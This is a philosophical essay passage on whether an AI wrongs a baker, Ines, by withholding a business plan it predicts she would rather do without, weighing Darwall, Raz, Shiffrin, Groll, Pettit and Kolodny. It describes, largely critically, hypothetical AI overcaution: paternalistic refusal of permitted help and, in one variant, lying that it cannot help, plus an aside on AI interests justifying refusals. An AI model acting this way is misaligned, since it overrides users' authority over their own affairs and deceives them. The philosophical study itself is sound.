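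A defender of the AI cannot rely on the claim that, unlike the parents, it follows Ines's own wishes and not merely a view of her welfare. Darwall thinks this difference matters because what people want, even rationally, can diverge from what benefits them, as when environmentalists work for results that will come only after their deaths. He suggests that we give weight to people's wishes anyway because we think they are entitled to a kind of vote in matters that concern them. But an election official who changed ballots to match how people would have voted with full information might produce a wiser result without counting their votes.

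The AI's accuracy may still affect how much good a refusal does, and so whether that good outweighs the person's claim. If the AI knew that Ines would use its plan in a way that killed her, it would have a strong reason to refuse even if the decision were hers. But much less is at stake in the bakery, and a person still has a claim even when another reason outweighs it.

### What Ines can demand

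The theory does not make every demand valid. For example, a stranger does not gain authority over your bicycle by demanding it. Ines might claim that she is entitled to the plan itself, that her decision settles how her own affairs are run, or only that the AI owes her an answer when she objects.

The claim to the plan is the hardest of these to support. Darwall says that we have some reason not to interfere with people's pursuit of their ends, "and perhaps to further" it, but this is a much weaker claim than that they can demand our help. He also draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who distinguished a favour, which is more than we can expect of one another, from an injury, which is less. Unless Ines already has some right to the plan, giving it to her looks like a favour.

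The best argument on Ines's side comes from an example in Stern (2014), *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*. A passer-by sees one person treading on another's foot and causing great pain. He could easily stop it at no risk to himself, and it seems that he must. Stern intends this as an objection to Darwall, since the obligation seems to come from the victim's suffering and not from anyone's authority. But Stern also considers the reply that the victim could reasonably resent a passer-by who walked on, which suggests that she was entitled to demand his help. If so, Ines might be entitled to demand help that the AI could give with hardly any effort.

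Still, this is the only claim that the AI's accuracy affects. The passer-by must help because he can relieve the victim's suffering. If the AI correctly predicts that a fully informed Ines would rather go without the plan, giving it to her may not serve the need on which her claim rests. So in variant 1, where the AI refuses openly, the theory supports a claim to the plan only if the claim has some other basis, such as a contract or settled custom. The same is true in variant 2, because lying to her about the plan does not give her a right to it. In variant 3 she gets the plan by insisting, but this does not show that she had a claim to it. If the AI gives way because of a private rule and thinks it would have owed her nothing if it had refused, it resembles the man who avoids stepping on people's feet but answers to nobody.

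The theory directly supports Ines's claim to have the final say over how her own affairs are run. It is less obvious that the AI violates this claim in variant 1, since it leaves her to run the bakery and seems to decide only what it will do itself. Similarly, the daughter's parents do not disrespect her by declining to cook.

But it matters why they decline. If they are tired, they are making a decision about their own evening. If they refuse to cook anything except broccoli because they think she ought to eat it, they are making a decision about her diet and using their control of the kitchen to enforce it. The AI has no reason of its own to refuse, such as being tired or busy. By assumption, it acts only on a conclusion about whether Ines should struggle, which is a question about her life. Someone who needs no reason to refuse can still do wrong by refusing for a particular reason, as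 when a landlady who could have left a room empty turns a lodger away because of his religion.

Ines's complaint is that the AI treated its own conclusion as final on a matter that was hers to settle. It follows that the AI could avoid this complaint by caring less. An AI that never gave anyone business advice would leave her just as badly off without deciding anything on her behalf. A theory about respect has to distinguish between refusals that have the same result, even if this implication sounds perverse. On balance the complaint seems real but modest in variant 1, because the AI leaves Ines free to run the bakery and hides nothing from her.

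In variant 2 the complaint is much stronger, because the lie also distorts her decision about whether to keep trading. In variant 3 the AI respects her decision, provided it gives way because the decision is hers. Its first refusal is then more like asking whether she is sure.

A claim to an answer is smaller than a claim to compliance. According to Darwall, a person subject to a second-personal reason is answerable "if not for compliance, then at least to give consideration". He also observes that considering someone's demand means recognising her authority to present it. That alone doesn't show that we must consider every demand we hear. But since running the bakery is Ines's business, the AI owes her at least a hearing on it.

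The AI in variant 1 explains its refusal, but it treats what Ines says only as evidence about her, never as a demand. To answer her in Darwall's sense, it would have to count the fact that she objects as a reason against refusing, even if other reasons outweighed it. This would not guarantee her much, because an AI could always give her objection a little weight and still refuse her every time. A planning committee that had already made up its mind could treat residents' letters the same way.

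In variant 2 she lacks even this, because the AI lies to her and she cannot object to a refusal that she mistakes for an inability. In variant 3 the AI does what she demands, which is the fullest answer she could get.

### Authority from being right

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the AI's defender a better argument. His "service conception" of authority is the main rival to Darwall's account. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers that an authority must serve its subjects by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

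The conception centers on the normal justification thesis. On this thesis, the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would follow the reasons that apply to her better by accepting A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas 2011) illustrates this with a speed limit. Over the years, a driver who keeps to the limit will do better than one who works out the fastest safe speed at each bend. For Raz, the limit therefore gives the driver a reason to obey it, and this reason replaces some of the considerations she would otherwise weigh.

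Suppose the AI tells Ines to work the problem out alone. It is always right about what she would want with full information, and she is often wrong. If her reasons for acting match those wishes, she will follow her reasons better by accepting its instructions. The AI then seems to have authority over her, and if it does, she has a duty to go along with its decision and no complaint against it.

Even then, its authority would not justify everything it did. Raz distinguishes having authority over people from being justified in using force on them. In his example, someone who knocks out and locks up people who have a dangerous disease may be justified in doing so to protect the public, but does not exercise authority over them. Authority would give Ines a reason to stop asking for the plan, but whether the AI may withhold it if she keeps asking is a separate question.

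Raz's second requirement, the independence condition, is that the matter must be one on which it is better to follow reason correctly than to decide for oneself without the help of an authority. This is plainly true of the safe speed on a wet road, but many people would say that it is better to choose a husband or a career for oneself, even if one makes some mistakes. Star and Delmas find Raz's wording a little unclear, and it does not list the matters that meet the condition. But the condition does mean that his theory, which otherwise gives authority to those who are right, does not do so on every matter.

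This is hard to apply to Ines because the AI wants her to decide for herself. It doesn't tell her how to save the bakery, but it does decide whether she gets help. Her fully informed self presumably wants her to struggle because she thinks running a business is worth doing by one's own judgment. Someone who thinks this probably also thinks she should choose when to ask for advice.

Someone can hold one of these views without the other, though. A runner may care about finishing a marathon unaided and still be happy for a coach to decide when she trains. So the independence condition gives some support to Ines in variant 1 but does not settle the matter.

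### The pension adviser

In *Authority and reasons*, Darwall (2010) attacked the normal justification thesis with an example about pensions, which McBride (2011) quotes at length in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. Darwall has reasons of prudence to save for retirement. Suppose he would follow them better if he did whatever a financial expert told him, and that he has no sufficient reason not to. The thesis then seems to give her authority over him. But she is not entitled to his obedience, and if he ignored her instructions he would be unwise but would not wrong her. In an earlier example, you will cook a better meal if you do as an expert in Chinese cooking says, but he has no standing to insist on it.

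Darwall argues that the thesis relies on reasons of the wrong kind. If you would benefit from treating someone as an authority, you have a reason to treat her as one, but that doesn't make her one, just as a reward for believing that the earth is flat isn't evidence that it's flat. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), he accepts Raz's point that an authority's directives replace some of our other reasons, but argues that they do so only because we are accountable for complying.

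Raz replied in the same journal in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality* (2010). He agrees that the financial expert has no practical authority, which is authority over what someone does. She is an authority only on what to believe. Once she has named the best fund and Darwall believes her, he knows which fund to choose as well as she does, so treating her instruction as binding no longer helps him choose better. The thesis does not apply, so the example does not refute it. Raz concludes that the thesis is not satisfied when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it expresses an expert's view of what is good to do.

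Coordination is different, because there may be no best side of the road to drive on until someone with the power to settle the question picks one. That side is then right because she picked it. An AI could have this kind of authority on Raz's theory. If it assigns delivery times to forty shops on a narrow street and tells Ines to unload at six, she should unload at six because it told her to. If it had told her seven, seven would have been right.

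The prediction about Ines is like the advice about pensions. The AI's view that she should struggle alone is an expert's view about what is good for her to do, and it would be just as correct if the AI never mentioned it. Once it has told her and she believes it, she knows what it knows on that point, and by Raz's own reply it has no authority to make her act accordingly. McBride notes a possible gap in that reply, which treats the expert's instruction as conditional, telling Darwall which fund to choose if he invests in one. A flat instruction to invest would need much wider knowledge of his life. The AI has this wider knowledge of Ines by assumption, but that doesn't exempt it from the reply, because its instruction would still be correct only as a view about what is good for her to do, not because the AI gave it.

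The AI faces a further difficulty, because Raz holds that the person subject to an authority must be able to know that the authority knows better. Ines has only the AI's word for its accuracy. If she could check its record, the AI might meet this requirement in variant 1, but it clearly does not in variant 2, where it hides the judgment it acts on.

Star and Delmas side with Raz against Darwall's main criticism of his thesis, and Stern thinks Raz's theory can explain how obligations bind us without anyone making a demand. If they are right, Darwall may be wrong about where authority comes from, and an AI could have authority over delivery times without any prior standing to give orders. But Darwall and Raz agree about the adviser, so a defender of the AI cannot use either theory to argue that being right about what Ines should do gives the AI a right to decide for her.

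### Demands nobody has made

*Rights and the second-person standpoint* presents Darwall with a dilemma. He holds that addressing a demand to someone gives her a reason she would not otherwise have had, and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way. The trouble seems to be that we have many obligations before anyone demands anything. If the demand creates the reason, it is hard to see how there was an obligation beforehand. If there was one, the demand seems to add nothing. The paper considers and rejects two ways out. One treats the moral community that makes the demands as a Kantian regulative ideal, which is something to reason by and not an actual group of people. The other uses "bipolar" obligation, which one person owes to another.

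Stern similarly asks how an ideal community's demand could create an actual obligation, any more than a hypothetical contract could bind anyone. This is awkward for Ines because, if a demand that nobody has voiced can bind the AI, a defender might say that the unvoiced demand of her fully informed self can bind it too, and that this self demands a refusal.

Darwall has a reasonable answer, however. He distinguishes everyone's authority to condemn a wrong from the special authority of the person wronged, who alone can demand compensation, waive it or forgive. An ideal demand may stand in for people who have said nothing, much as the law distributes the property of someone who dies without a will. It doesn't follow that an ideal demand can replace the instructions of someone who, like Ines, is present and has said what she wants.

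Ines's complaint in variant 1 also holds if only voiced demands count, since she can voice hers. Variant 2 is harder because the lie keeps her from making a demand she would otherwise have made, and it would be absurd if this excused the AI. The notion of a bipolar obligation handles this case better, whether or not it solves the problem for Darwall's theory. Stern suggests that the wrong done to a person may be enough to explain the obligation, without any authority to make demands. On that view, the AI wrongs Ines by deceiving her, even though she never learns there was anything to object to.

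### An agent that recognises no demands

In her commentary *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (2007), Christine Korsgaard, who works in the same Kantian tradition, welcomes the idea of a second-personal reason because it explains what it is to owe something to someone. We may have a duty to look after a painting, but we don't owe that duty to the painting. She disagrees with Darwall about where the authority comes from, because she thinks a person who asks herself whether to act on a desire is already giving herself orders and is answerable to herself for obeying them. Authority, in her view, begins in self-government rather than in our dealings with others. This disagreement doesn't weaken Ines's position, since an AI that takes over a decision from someone capable of governing herself seems at least as objectionable on Korsgaard's view.

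Her next objection may be more serious. Imagine a commander and a soldier who both believe that rank simply makes it fitting for inferiors to obey. The commander gives orders, and the soldier obeys and accepts blame when he does not. Neither seems to presuppose that they are equals, so it is unclear how giving orders could commit anyone to equality. Knowledge could take the place of rank. If people and AI systems both came to believe that knowing more makes it fitting to be obeyed, an AI could give Ines orders, and she could accept them, without either supposing that she had any authority of her own.

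This seems a serious problem for Darwall's attempt to derive equality from the practice of making demands. His account of the daughter and the broccoli depends only on the premise that competent adults have authority over their own lives, which most people accept on other grounds. Without the derivation, though, the theory offers little argument against someone who sincerely believes that the wise should rule, and an AI's accuracy is likely to make that belief more tempting.

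Korsgaard also asks why anyone must take part in the practice. Darwall thinks there could be a "naive practical reasoner", who treats desires as perceptions of what is valuable and acts only to bring about valuable states of the world. The AI that refuses Ines is very like this agent, because it treats whatever she says as evidence about which outcome to bring about. Korsgaard wonders whether such an agent fails to see reasons it has, or merely lacks reasons it would have had by joining in. Darwall takes the first view. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that he is entitled to it, and asks why the agent should count as deficient and not just different, since an oak is not deficient because it cannot walk. If the reviewer is right, the AI makes no mistake when it treats Ines's objection only as evidence.

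But the AI takes some part in the practice. Korsgaard is tempted to say that anyone who talks to others and expects them to understand is already making claims on them. In variant 1, the AI explains itself to Ines and expects her to accept its explanation as a reason. In variant 2, it needs her to take its word. It would be strange if she could make no such claims on it in return.

A wrong also does not usually depend on whether the wrongdoer recognises it. Darwall holds that even universal disrespect could not destroy a person's dignity, and a slave-owner who sincerely sees no claim in his slaves' protests still wrongs them. But on Darwall's theory, we can blame an agent and hold it responsible only if it can recognise our authority and hold itself to our demands. If the AI cannot do this, Ines will have to address her demand to whoever decided how it treats people.

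## Refusing help for someone's own good

A refusal can wrong someone because of the reason behind it, as with the landlady and her lodger. The AI refuses Ines for her own good, so the obvious charge is paternalism, which means substituting one's own judgment for another person's, for that person's good, in a matter that is theirs to decide. Philosophers disagree about whether merely declining to help can be paternalistic.

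The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry defines a person as acting paternalistically if what she does or omits interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because she thinks it will do the other good. The entry gives the example of a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to find any interference, although the father acts on a low opinion of the child's judgment. By this definition, the AI in variant 1 is paternalistic only if its refusal interferes with Ines, which again raises the question of the baseline.

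### Paternalism by omission

In a 2000 article on contract law, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposed a wider definition of paternalism that doesn't require interference. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, gives an example that he says echoes one of hers. Martha refuses to help Mary, a fellow student, with a maths problem because she believes it is better for Mary to figure it out alone. Mary is as free as she was before, but Martha has acted on her own view of how Mary should learn, which is for Mary to decide.

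Under Shiffrin's definition, which Groll (2018) quotes in full in *Paternalism and Rights*, one person's behaviour towards another is paternalistic if it meets four conditions. Either an action or an omission can meet them.

1. It aims to affect the other person, or to avoid affecting her, or does so with something in her legitimate sphere of control.
2. It substitutes the first person's judgment or agency for hers.
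3. It concerns her own interests or matters that are legitimately hers to control.
4. The first person does it because he regards his judgment or agency as in some respect superior to hers.

Nothing in this list requires the paternalist to be mistaken. In a passage Hausman quotes, Shiffrin calls the superiority "perhaps only alleged", which implies that it may be real.

The AI seems to meet all four conditions in variant 1. It refuses in order to affect how Ines runs her bakery, and it trusts its prediction over her request, which is the only judgment she has actually made.

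On this account, the reason behind a refusal matters more than its effect. Hausman mentions conservatives who would cut unemployment insurance because they think it discourages work and so harms the unemployed. That cut would be paternalistic, but the same cut made to save money would not be, even though the unemployed would lose just as much. So the other helpers in variant 5 make little difference to this complaint, because the AI still refuses Ines for the same reason.

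Shiffrin also holds that someone can act paternalistically while staying within her rights. If so, the AI could be paternalistic toward Ines without violating any claim of hers.

### Is a true judgment an insult?

The most familiar complaint about paternalists is that they don't know best. Hausman thinks policy makers can never learn the detailed aspirations that guide individual choices. A cafeteria manager who hides the chocolate cake behind the fruit can't know that one customer has just lost his job and needs the cake. By assumption, the AI knows such things about everyone.

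Some philosophers would therefore drop the objection to paternalism. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Richard Arneson concludes that even Feinberg's best arguments for a near-absolute right to run one's own life fail, and that nobody has a successful case against hard paternalism, which is paternalism toward competent adults. If he is right, an accurate and benevolent AI is about as good a paternalist as anyone could want.

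Jonathan Quong explains what is wrong with paternalism without assuming that the paternalist is mistaken about what is good for someone. On his account, paternalism involves a negative judgment of a person's ability to pursue her own interests, and acting on that judgment treats an adult as less than an equal. It isn't obvious that the AI judges Ines this way, since lacking information doesn't make her incapable of pursuing her interests. But in variant 1 the AI tells her what it has predicted. If she believes it and still insists, the AI must think that she will not act on her own better judgment, or that she is weighing the matter badly even with this information, which is much closer to the judgment Quong describes.

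The insulting belief behind a refusal may also be true. David Enoch presses this point in a 2016 paper on paternalism by asking how we ought to assess beliefs in general. If the evidence shows that a friend can't keep to a budget, believing it seems no more an offence against her than believing that she is tall. One might answer that insulting beliefs need more evidence than others, because we should be surer of a belief when a mistake would do more harm. Enoch argues that such replies fail. Even if they succeeded, the AI would meet whatever standard of evidence we set.

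The insult is weaker still if the AI reasons better than everybody. A teacher who calls one pupil slow ranks her below her classmates, but an AI that predicts people's considered wishes better than any human does not rank any person below another. Ines may take it personally that Tomas got his plan and she did not, but the AI refused her because of what she would want, not because she is less able than he is.

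Volberg (2015) argues in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing* that Quong's judgmental account of paternalism will make impossible demands on us if paternalism is prima facie wrong and we have a duty to reduce wrongness in the world.

So the insult is a poor explanation of the wrong when the judgment is true. But a true judgment about someone's abilities doesn't settle who should decide. In an example from an LSE blog post, Tina substitutes her judgment for Ursula's about Ursula's education. Ursula may concede that Tina is better equipped to choose where Ursula should study, and still deny that this entitles Tina to guide her choices. Enoch likewise finds the fault in what the paternalist does, not in what she believes. Van Oosterum counts Enoch and Groll among the defenders of an "exclusionary strategy", on which the fact that something would be good for a competent adult is a reason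 others must set aside when the choice is hers.

### Whose decision it was

*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) shows most clearly what setting a reason aside involves. Bob has had a stroke and needs a surgically placed feeding tube to survive. He understands the risks and benefits, and refuses. A doctor who operated anyway would be paternalistic. But even if she leaves him alone, Bob can object if she tells him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it, since it was never her decision.

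This second doctor gives Bob's wishes great weight when she works out what is good for him, and in this case they outweigh everything else. Groll calls a will treated this way "substantially decisive". The doctor should have treated Bob's will as "structurally decisive", so that his refusal settled the matter without her weighing what was good for him. Weighing a patient's wishes as part of his good is right for another patient, Carl, who is confused, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and can't grasp what the surgery involves. Someone else has to decide for Carl, and may reasonably count his distress at the idea of surgery as one consideration among others.

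The AI treats Ines as if she were Carl, taking her request into account as it reaches its own conclusion. More surprisingly, it treats Tomas in much the same way. He gets his plan because his fully informed self would want it, so his position is like Bob's with the second doctor, who gives Bob what he wants but thinks the decision is hers.

Groll doesn't think all such treatment is impermissible. He imagines that Zella's employees petition her to ban trans fats from the company cafeteria, and she agrees because she is persuaded that the ban would be good for them. Eleanor imposes the same ban although her employees unanimously oppose it. Both act for their employees' good without treating the employees' wishes as decisive, but only Eleanor seems to do wrong. In 2012 Groll explained that this was because she believed her employees were likely to judge badly. By that explanation Tomas has little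 to complain about, since the AI agrees with him. But Groll's test is whether the paternalist thinks her own judgment is needed to check the other person's, and the AI checks every request against its prediction before it helps anyone.

The explanation also shares a problem with the view that paternalism is wrong because it is insulting. Groll saw that a paternalist is often justified in thinking that someone will choose badly, and he called it "a hard question" why intervening should still be wrong. By 2018 Enoch's criticism of the insult view had more or less convinced him. He argued instead that competent people have the right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good, and that anyone else needs authorization to do so.

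Groll's test case is the closest in this literature to the bakery case. Fatima is losing her hearing because she goes to loud concerts without earplugs. She needs Rob's car to get to the next one, and he hides his keys to protect her hearing. Fatima has no claim to the car, but Groll thinks Rob still wrongs her, because her good is his only reason for hiding the keys. If a right of this kind exists, the AI wrongs Ines in variant 1 even if she had no claim to the plan and no reason to expect it.

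Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, replies that this right would count too many acts as infringements. Suppose Amy buys her co-worker Sam a book for his birthday, purely to please him. Groll would say that Sam has implicitly authorized the present. Sheintul doubts that co-workers give each other such permission. She also thinks that if Amy had infringed a right of Sam's, even permissibly, Amy would owe him something like an apology, which Sheintul finds absurd. In her view, the present would be objectionable only if Sam had told Amy that he didn't want a book. Sheintul suggests that any right at stake is a right against others taking over matters within one's legitimate control, including by ignoring one's decisions about them. She leaves open whether people have this right.

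The AI does badly on this proposal too, since it overrides an explicit request. But the proposal depends on the helper's reasons more than it seems to. Sheintul says that Rob interferes with Fatima's choices about her hearing. If he had hidden the keys to save petrol, she would still have missed the concert, but nobody would say that he had taken over a decision about her hearing. His refusal counts as a takeover because of his reason for it. The right Groll proposes therefore seems closer to the truth about refusals, even if it needs to be narrowed to allow birthday presents.

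### The teacher, the coach, the friend and the parent

People often withhold help for someone's own good without wronging her, so a defender of the AI can ask why it should be different. But in most of these cases, something besides being right about what is good for her makes it permissible to refuse.

By enrolling, a student permits a teacher to withhold answers. Groll denies that it is paternalistic for a professor to make students hand in drafts they would rather not write, since they authorize the professor to structure the class partly for the students' own good. Martha refuses Mary for the same reason a teacher would, but she has no such authority, because Mary asked her as a fellow student. A professor who refused to write a reference so that a student would learn to find work unaided would exceed the authority that enrolment gives. Schoolchildren mostly haven't chosen to enrol, so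 their teachers' authority must rest partly on the children's immaturity.

A coach's permission to withhold help comes from his role and usually from the athlete who hired him. When a climber asks which hold to reach for and her coach stays silent, he is helping her become a better climber, which is what she pays him for. Ines, however, asked the AI to save a bakery. If she had signed up with an AI business tutor, its refusal to give her a finished plan would be unobjectionable, much as it is in variant 4, where she asked the AI in advance to refuse her. But a coach's permission does not extend to real emergencies. If the climber is frightened and asks him to lower her, he should lower her, however sure he is that she would later be proud of having gone on.

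A friend who refuses to lend Ines money usually has reasons of his own, such as needing the money or expecting not to be repaid. If he has plenty to spare and refuses only because he thinks the debt would be bad for her, he is in Rob's position. Motives for refusing are often mixed, and Groll discusses this in connection with Eleanor. He is inclined to call her decision paternalistic if concern for her employees' good would have been enough on its own to motivate it, and less inclined if she needed another reason as well.

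Close friends may have a second justification for refusing help, which is permission. Groll thinks romantic partners give each other open-ended but limited permission to look out for each other's good, and something similar plausibly holds between old friends. A friend of twenty years can tell Ines "you'd hate owing me money" as part of a relationship in which she says such things to him too. The AI may understand her better than the friend does, but that doesn't give it her permission.

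Parents have the broadest licence to refuse things for someone's own good, because children are immature. If Fatima is ten and her father forbids the concert, he does nothing wrong. Shiffrin doesn't call this paternalism, which for her means treating competent adults like children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill thought that anyone who opposes paternalism towards a child bears the burden of proof, whereas for an adult of sound mind the burden falls on anyone who favours it.

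Parents have authority over a ten-year-old because the child isn't yet competent to run a life. Ines is competent to run hers, so a defender of the AI can't justify its power over her by comparing it to a parent, even though the gap between its reasoning and hers may be wider than the gap between a parent's and a child's. If a wide gap were enough, a brilliant mother would keep control of her average son when he was forty. Bob's doctor presumably knows far more about strokes than Bob does, but Bob still decides about his feeding tube.

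The defender could answer that the level of competence required depends on the decision. Someone can be competent to refuse surgery but not to judge a complicated financial product, and if AI systems made the world much harder to understand, ordinary adults might be competent to make fewer and fewer decisions. That is possible, but Ines needs to decide whether she wants help with her bakery, and someone who has been running one is well able to decide that.

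### The helper's right to say no

Most refusals need no special justification, because helping takes time and effort that belong to the helper. If Ines asks a neighbour to look over her accounts, he may decline because he would rather watch football. Groll allows doctors some of the same freedom. Bob's right to refuse an operation doesn't give him a right to demand one from his doctor, since she may have legitimate reasons against it that have nothing to do with him. But on the view Groll is exploring, Bob can demand that she not refuse simply for his own good.

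There is a good argument that people should be free to refuse help even for bad reasons. If they could refuse only for good ones, they would have to explain their motives to anyone who wanted something from them, and Martha could always claim to be busy. A rule that protects people's time therefore also protects some paternalistic refusals. Nobody should make Martha do the maths problem, even if Mary has a fair complaint about why she refused.

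The AI in the bakery case would not lose an evening by helping. Hausman points out that refusing also saves Martha trouble, and he suggests counting a policy as paternalistic only if its makers would still have adopted it without their other reasons. The AI's only reason for refusing is the person's own good. If it also has no interests of its own, requiring it to help would not burden it, so the defense of Martha's refusal does not apply to the AI. Its refusal is harder to defend than hers, even though its judgment is better.

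The answer changes if AI systems have interests, which is disputed. If some requests distressed the AI, or if constant requests interrupted projects of its own, it would have the same kind of reason to refuse as the neighbour. A duty to serve everyone who asked would then put it in a position uncomfortably like that of the slave in the republican examples. There would be a strong case for letting it say no without having to justify each refusal.

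However, a neighbour's freedom to refuse is tolerable partly because Ines has other neighbours. An AI that most people rely on would refuse everyone in her situation at once, and people in comparable positions already lose some of their freedom to refuse. A doctor on duty, for example, can't turn away an emergency just because she would rather go home. One can reply that this is a reason to ensure there are other helpers, not to compel a being that suffers from the work. That reply is persuasive for the bakery, but much less so in variant 6, where Ines is in severe pain and may have nowhere else to go.

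A right to refuse would protect the AI from being forced to help, but it wouldn't make the AI's reason for refusing a good one. The AI refuses Ines only out of goodwill, not because of any interests it might have, so she could still complain that it treats her like Carl.

The AI's reason might instead concern its own part in the matter. Groll acknowledges that if Rob hides his keys mainly to avoid contributing to Fatima's deafness, he may not be acting paternalistically, or not straightforwardly. Shiffrin's article applies this idea to courts that refuse to enforce grossly one-sided contracts. Critics call this paternalism towards the person who signed. Shiffrin thinks the label is misleading, since a court can have its own reasons for not helping to enforce exploitation. Similarly, an AI with a conscience might not want to be the one to spoil something that Ines would value on reflection.

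Any paternalist could make that claim, but variant 5 would test it. An AI that objects only to taking part itself has no reason to stop others from helping Ines, so it could tell her that other helpers exist and leave the choice to her. An AI acting for her good would have a reason to keep quiet about them, because it would not want her to get the plan from anyone.

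## Whether the AI or its makers hold the power

The company that trained the AI that refuses Ines could presumably have trained it differently, so her complaint may be against the company. But if the AI cannot answer for what it does and no one at the company chose the refusal, there may be no one she can hold responsible. Who is at fault also depends on whether the charge is domination, subordination or wronging, because each requires something different of the accused.

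### What an agent needs in order to dominate

Only an agent can dominate people, but for Pettit an agent is anything that reliably pursues its goals, guided by its picture of the circumstances. Some agents work out a new plan for whatever comes up, as a local council does when it tries to reduce dangers on the roads, in schools and at the beach. Others have a ready response for each of a few situations, like lifesavers with one drill for rip currents and another for cramp. Pettit thinks both kinds can dominate people.

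The AI in the bakery case is like the council because it forms a picture of Ines, works out what she would want, and would act differently if the facts about her changed. A program that blocked every message containing the words "business plan" would be more like a lock, and anyone it blocked would be subject to the power of whoever installed it.

Some philosophers would deny that any AI has goals. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, discusses one argument for this view, based on John Haugeland's idea that a system must "give a damn", which requires having a body and living in a social world. Bales replies that future systems might give a damn, and that the sort of goal-seeking that makes AI worrying may not require it. Pettit's test does not require caring. Companies and states pass it, though a company does not mind losing money the way its owner does.

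Pettit requires a dominating agent to know its own means. By that requirement, an AI that didn't notice the makings of a plan in its analysis would not dominate Ines, even though her bakery would still close. An AI can't easily evade the requirement on purpose. Even if it never works out a plan until it has decided to share one, it knows that it could, much as a locksmith knows that he can open a door before he has cut the key. So an AI that knows it could help has power over each person it could refuse, wherever refusing would be interference.

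It is less obvious which AI has this power. Bales notes that it is unclear how to count AI systems, since many copies of one system may run at once. If Ines starts a new conversation, she may reach a different copy, which will refuse her for the same reason, just as another clerk at a call centre would follow the same policy. It seems best to say that the system has the power, whichever copy answers.

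### Why Kolodny would not call the AI her superior

Niko Kolodny's theory in *The Pecking Order* (2023) replaces domination with subordination, which means being the social inferior of another individual person. According to Sharp's *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (2023), Kolodny starts from common convictions, such as that discrimination and corruption are wrong. He argues that two familiar kinds of claim, to have others improve our situation and not to have them invade our bodies or property, cannot fully explain these convictions. He concludes that people also have a basic claim against being set beneath one another.

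Someone can be above Ines in Kolodny's sense by having power over her, by having more power over other people than she has, or by being held in higher regard without deserving it. As Pettit reads the theory, the inequality must also show in how the two act or feel. The stronger person may use the power, or endorse it, for instance by accepting gifts meant to placate him. The weaker one may submit to it by feeling afraid, or grateful that he leaves her alone.

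Not every such inequality is objectionable. Icardi, in *Relations of Inferiority*, gives the example of a pupil, who need not have any complaint about being unequal to a teacher. Kolodny calls the features that make an inequality harmless, or less harmful, tempering factors. James Wilson (2024), reviewing *The Pecking Order*, lists several. The inequality may be brief, easy to escape or confined to a few matters, or the two people may be equals in some other recognised relationship. A driving examiner has considerable power over a candidate for forty minutes, but the candidate can book another test and has the same vote as the examiner. State officials are harder to escape, so Kolodny adds further factors for them. They should use no more discretion than the purpose of their office justifies, and the people subject to them should have an equal opportunity to influence what they do.

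Kolodny's claim against inferiority does not apply to an AI, because it concerns inferiority to "another natural individual" (Kolodny (2022), *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*). He repeats the restriction in his replies to critics (Kolodny (2025), *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*). Part of his reason is that it would be a category mistake to rank a person below a collective body. A Norwegian may have less power than Norway, but she is not its social inferior. By the same reasoning, Ines could not be the inferior of an AI, even one that ran her whole town. Although inferiority, the complaint Kolodny thinks most important, would be missing, he could still object to such an AI if it invaded people's homes, and he allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself.

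An AI is less like a collective body than a state is, because people can converse with an AI and could come to defer to it and be grateful for its indulgence, as they might with a human superior. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) treats hierarchy as a way for people with unequal authority to coordinate for mutual benefit, and considers how it carries over when an AI takes the superior role. Kolodny's answer depends on why inferiority is bad, and Sharp complains that Kolodny never says which interest the claim against inferiority protects. If deference is bad because it wears down a person's ability to run her own life, deferring to an AI could do the same damage. If it is bad because human beings ought to be one another's equals, an AI is not a party to that equality. Kolodny traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of social animals, which fits the second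 explanation better, though he does not claim that this origin justifies the dislike.

An AI could still put some people above others. Kolodny imagines a society without taxis where private drivers pick up white hitchhikers and, out of prejudice, never black ones. He does not think that refusing someone a lift interferes with her choice, but the pattern of refusals leaves black people with less power than white people. An accurate AI might produce a similar pattern without any prejudice. If people from families that prize hard work were more likely to want, on reflection, to struggle alone, the AI would refuse them more often, and their businesses would do worse than other people's. The single refusal in the case of Ines and Tomas does not create a hierarchy, but a million similar refusals might.

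Pettit objects that on Kolodny's theory goodwill alone could cure subordination. To test this on the bakery, suppose a human consultant replaces the AI and knows Ines equally well. In variant 1, his goodwill does not prevent him from subordinating her, because he uses his power by refusing her, and she knows it. In variant 2, he falsely tells her that he cannot help. If a use of power subordinates the weaker person only when she is aware of it, as Pettit presumes, Ines is not subordinated, because she never learns that he had any power. Kolodny can still condemn the lie on other grounds, but it is awkward for his theory that the consultant escapes this charge by deceiving her. Tomas, who gets his plan, would be subordinate only if he were afraid or felt grateful that the consultant had not refused him. He could then end the subordination by changing his attitude, and Pettit finds it strange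 that the weaker party may be to blame for being subordinated.

### Whether something that cannot answer can wrong her

If a tree falls on the bakery, Ines is worse off but nobody has wronged her. If a two-year-old throws a stone through the window, she may have a claim against his parents, but it would be silly to resent the child. It is harder to say whether an AI can wrong her, because it explains itself, and may apologise, in the same words as a responsible adult.

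The AI in variant 1 is not accountable to Ines in Darwall's sense, since it treats her objections only as evidence. That may be a result of its training rather than a limit on all AIs. Another AI might stop withholding the plan whenever Ines objected and explain that the decision was hers. Whether it would really recognise her authority, or only behave as though it did, depends on unsettled questions about AI minds. Ines would get the plan either way, but blaming an AI for refusing her could make sense only if it were able to really recognise her authority.

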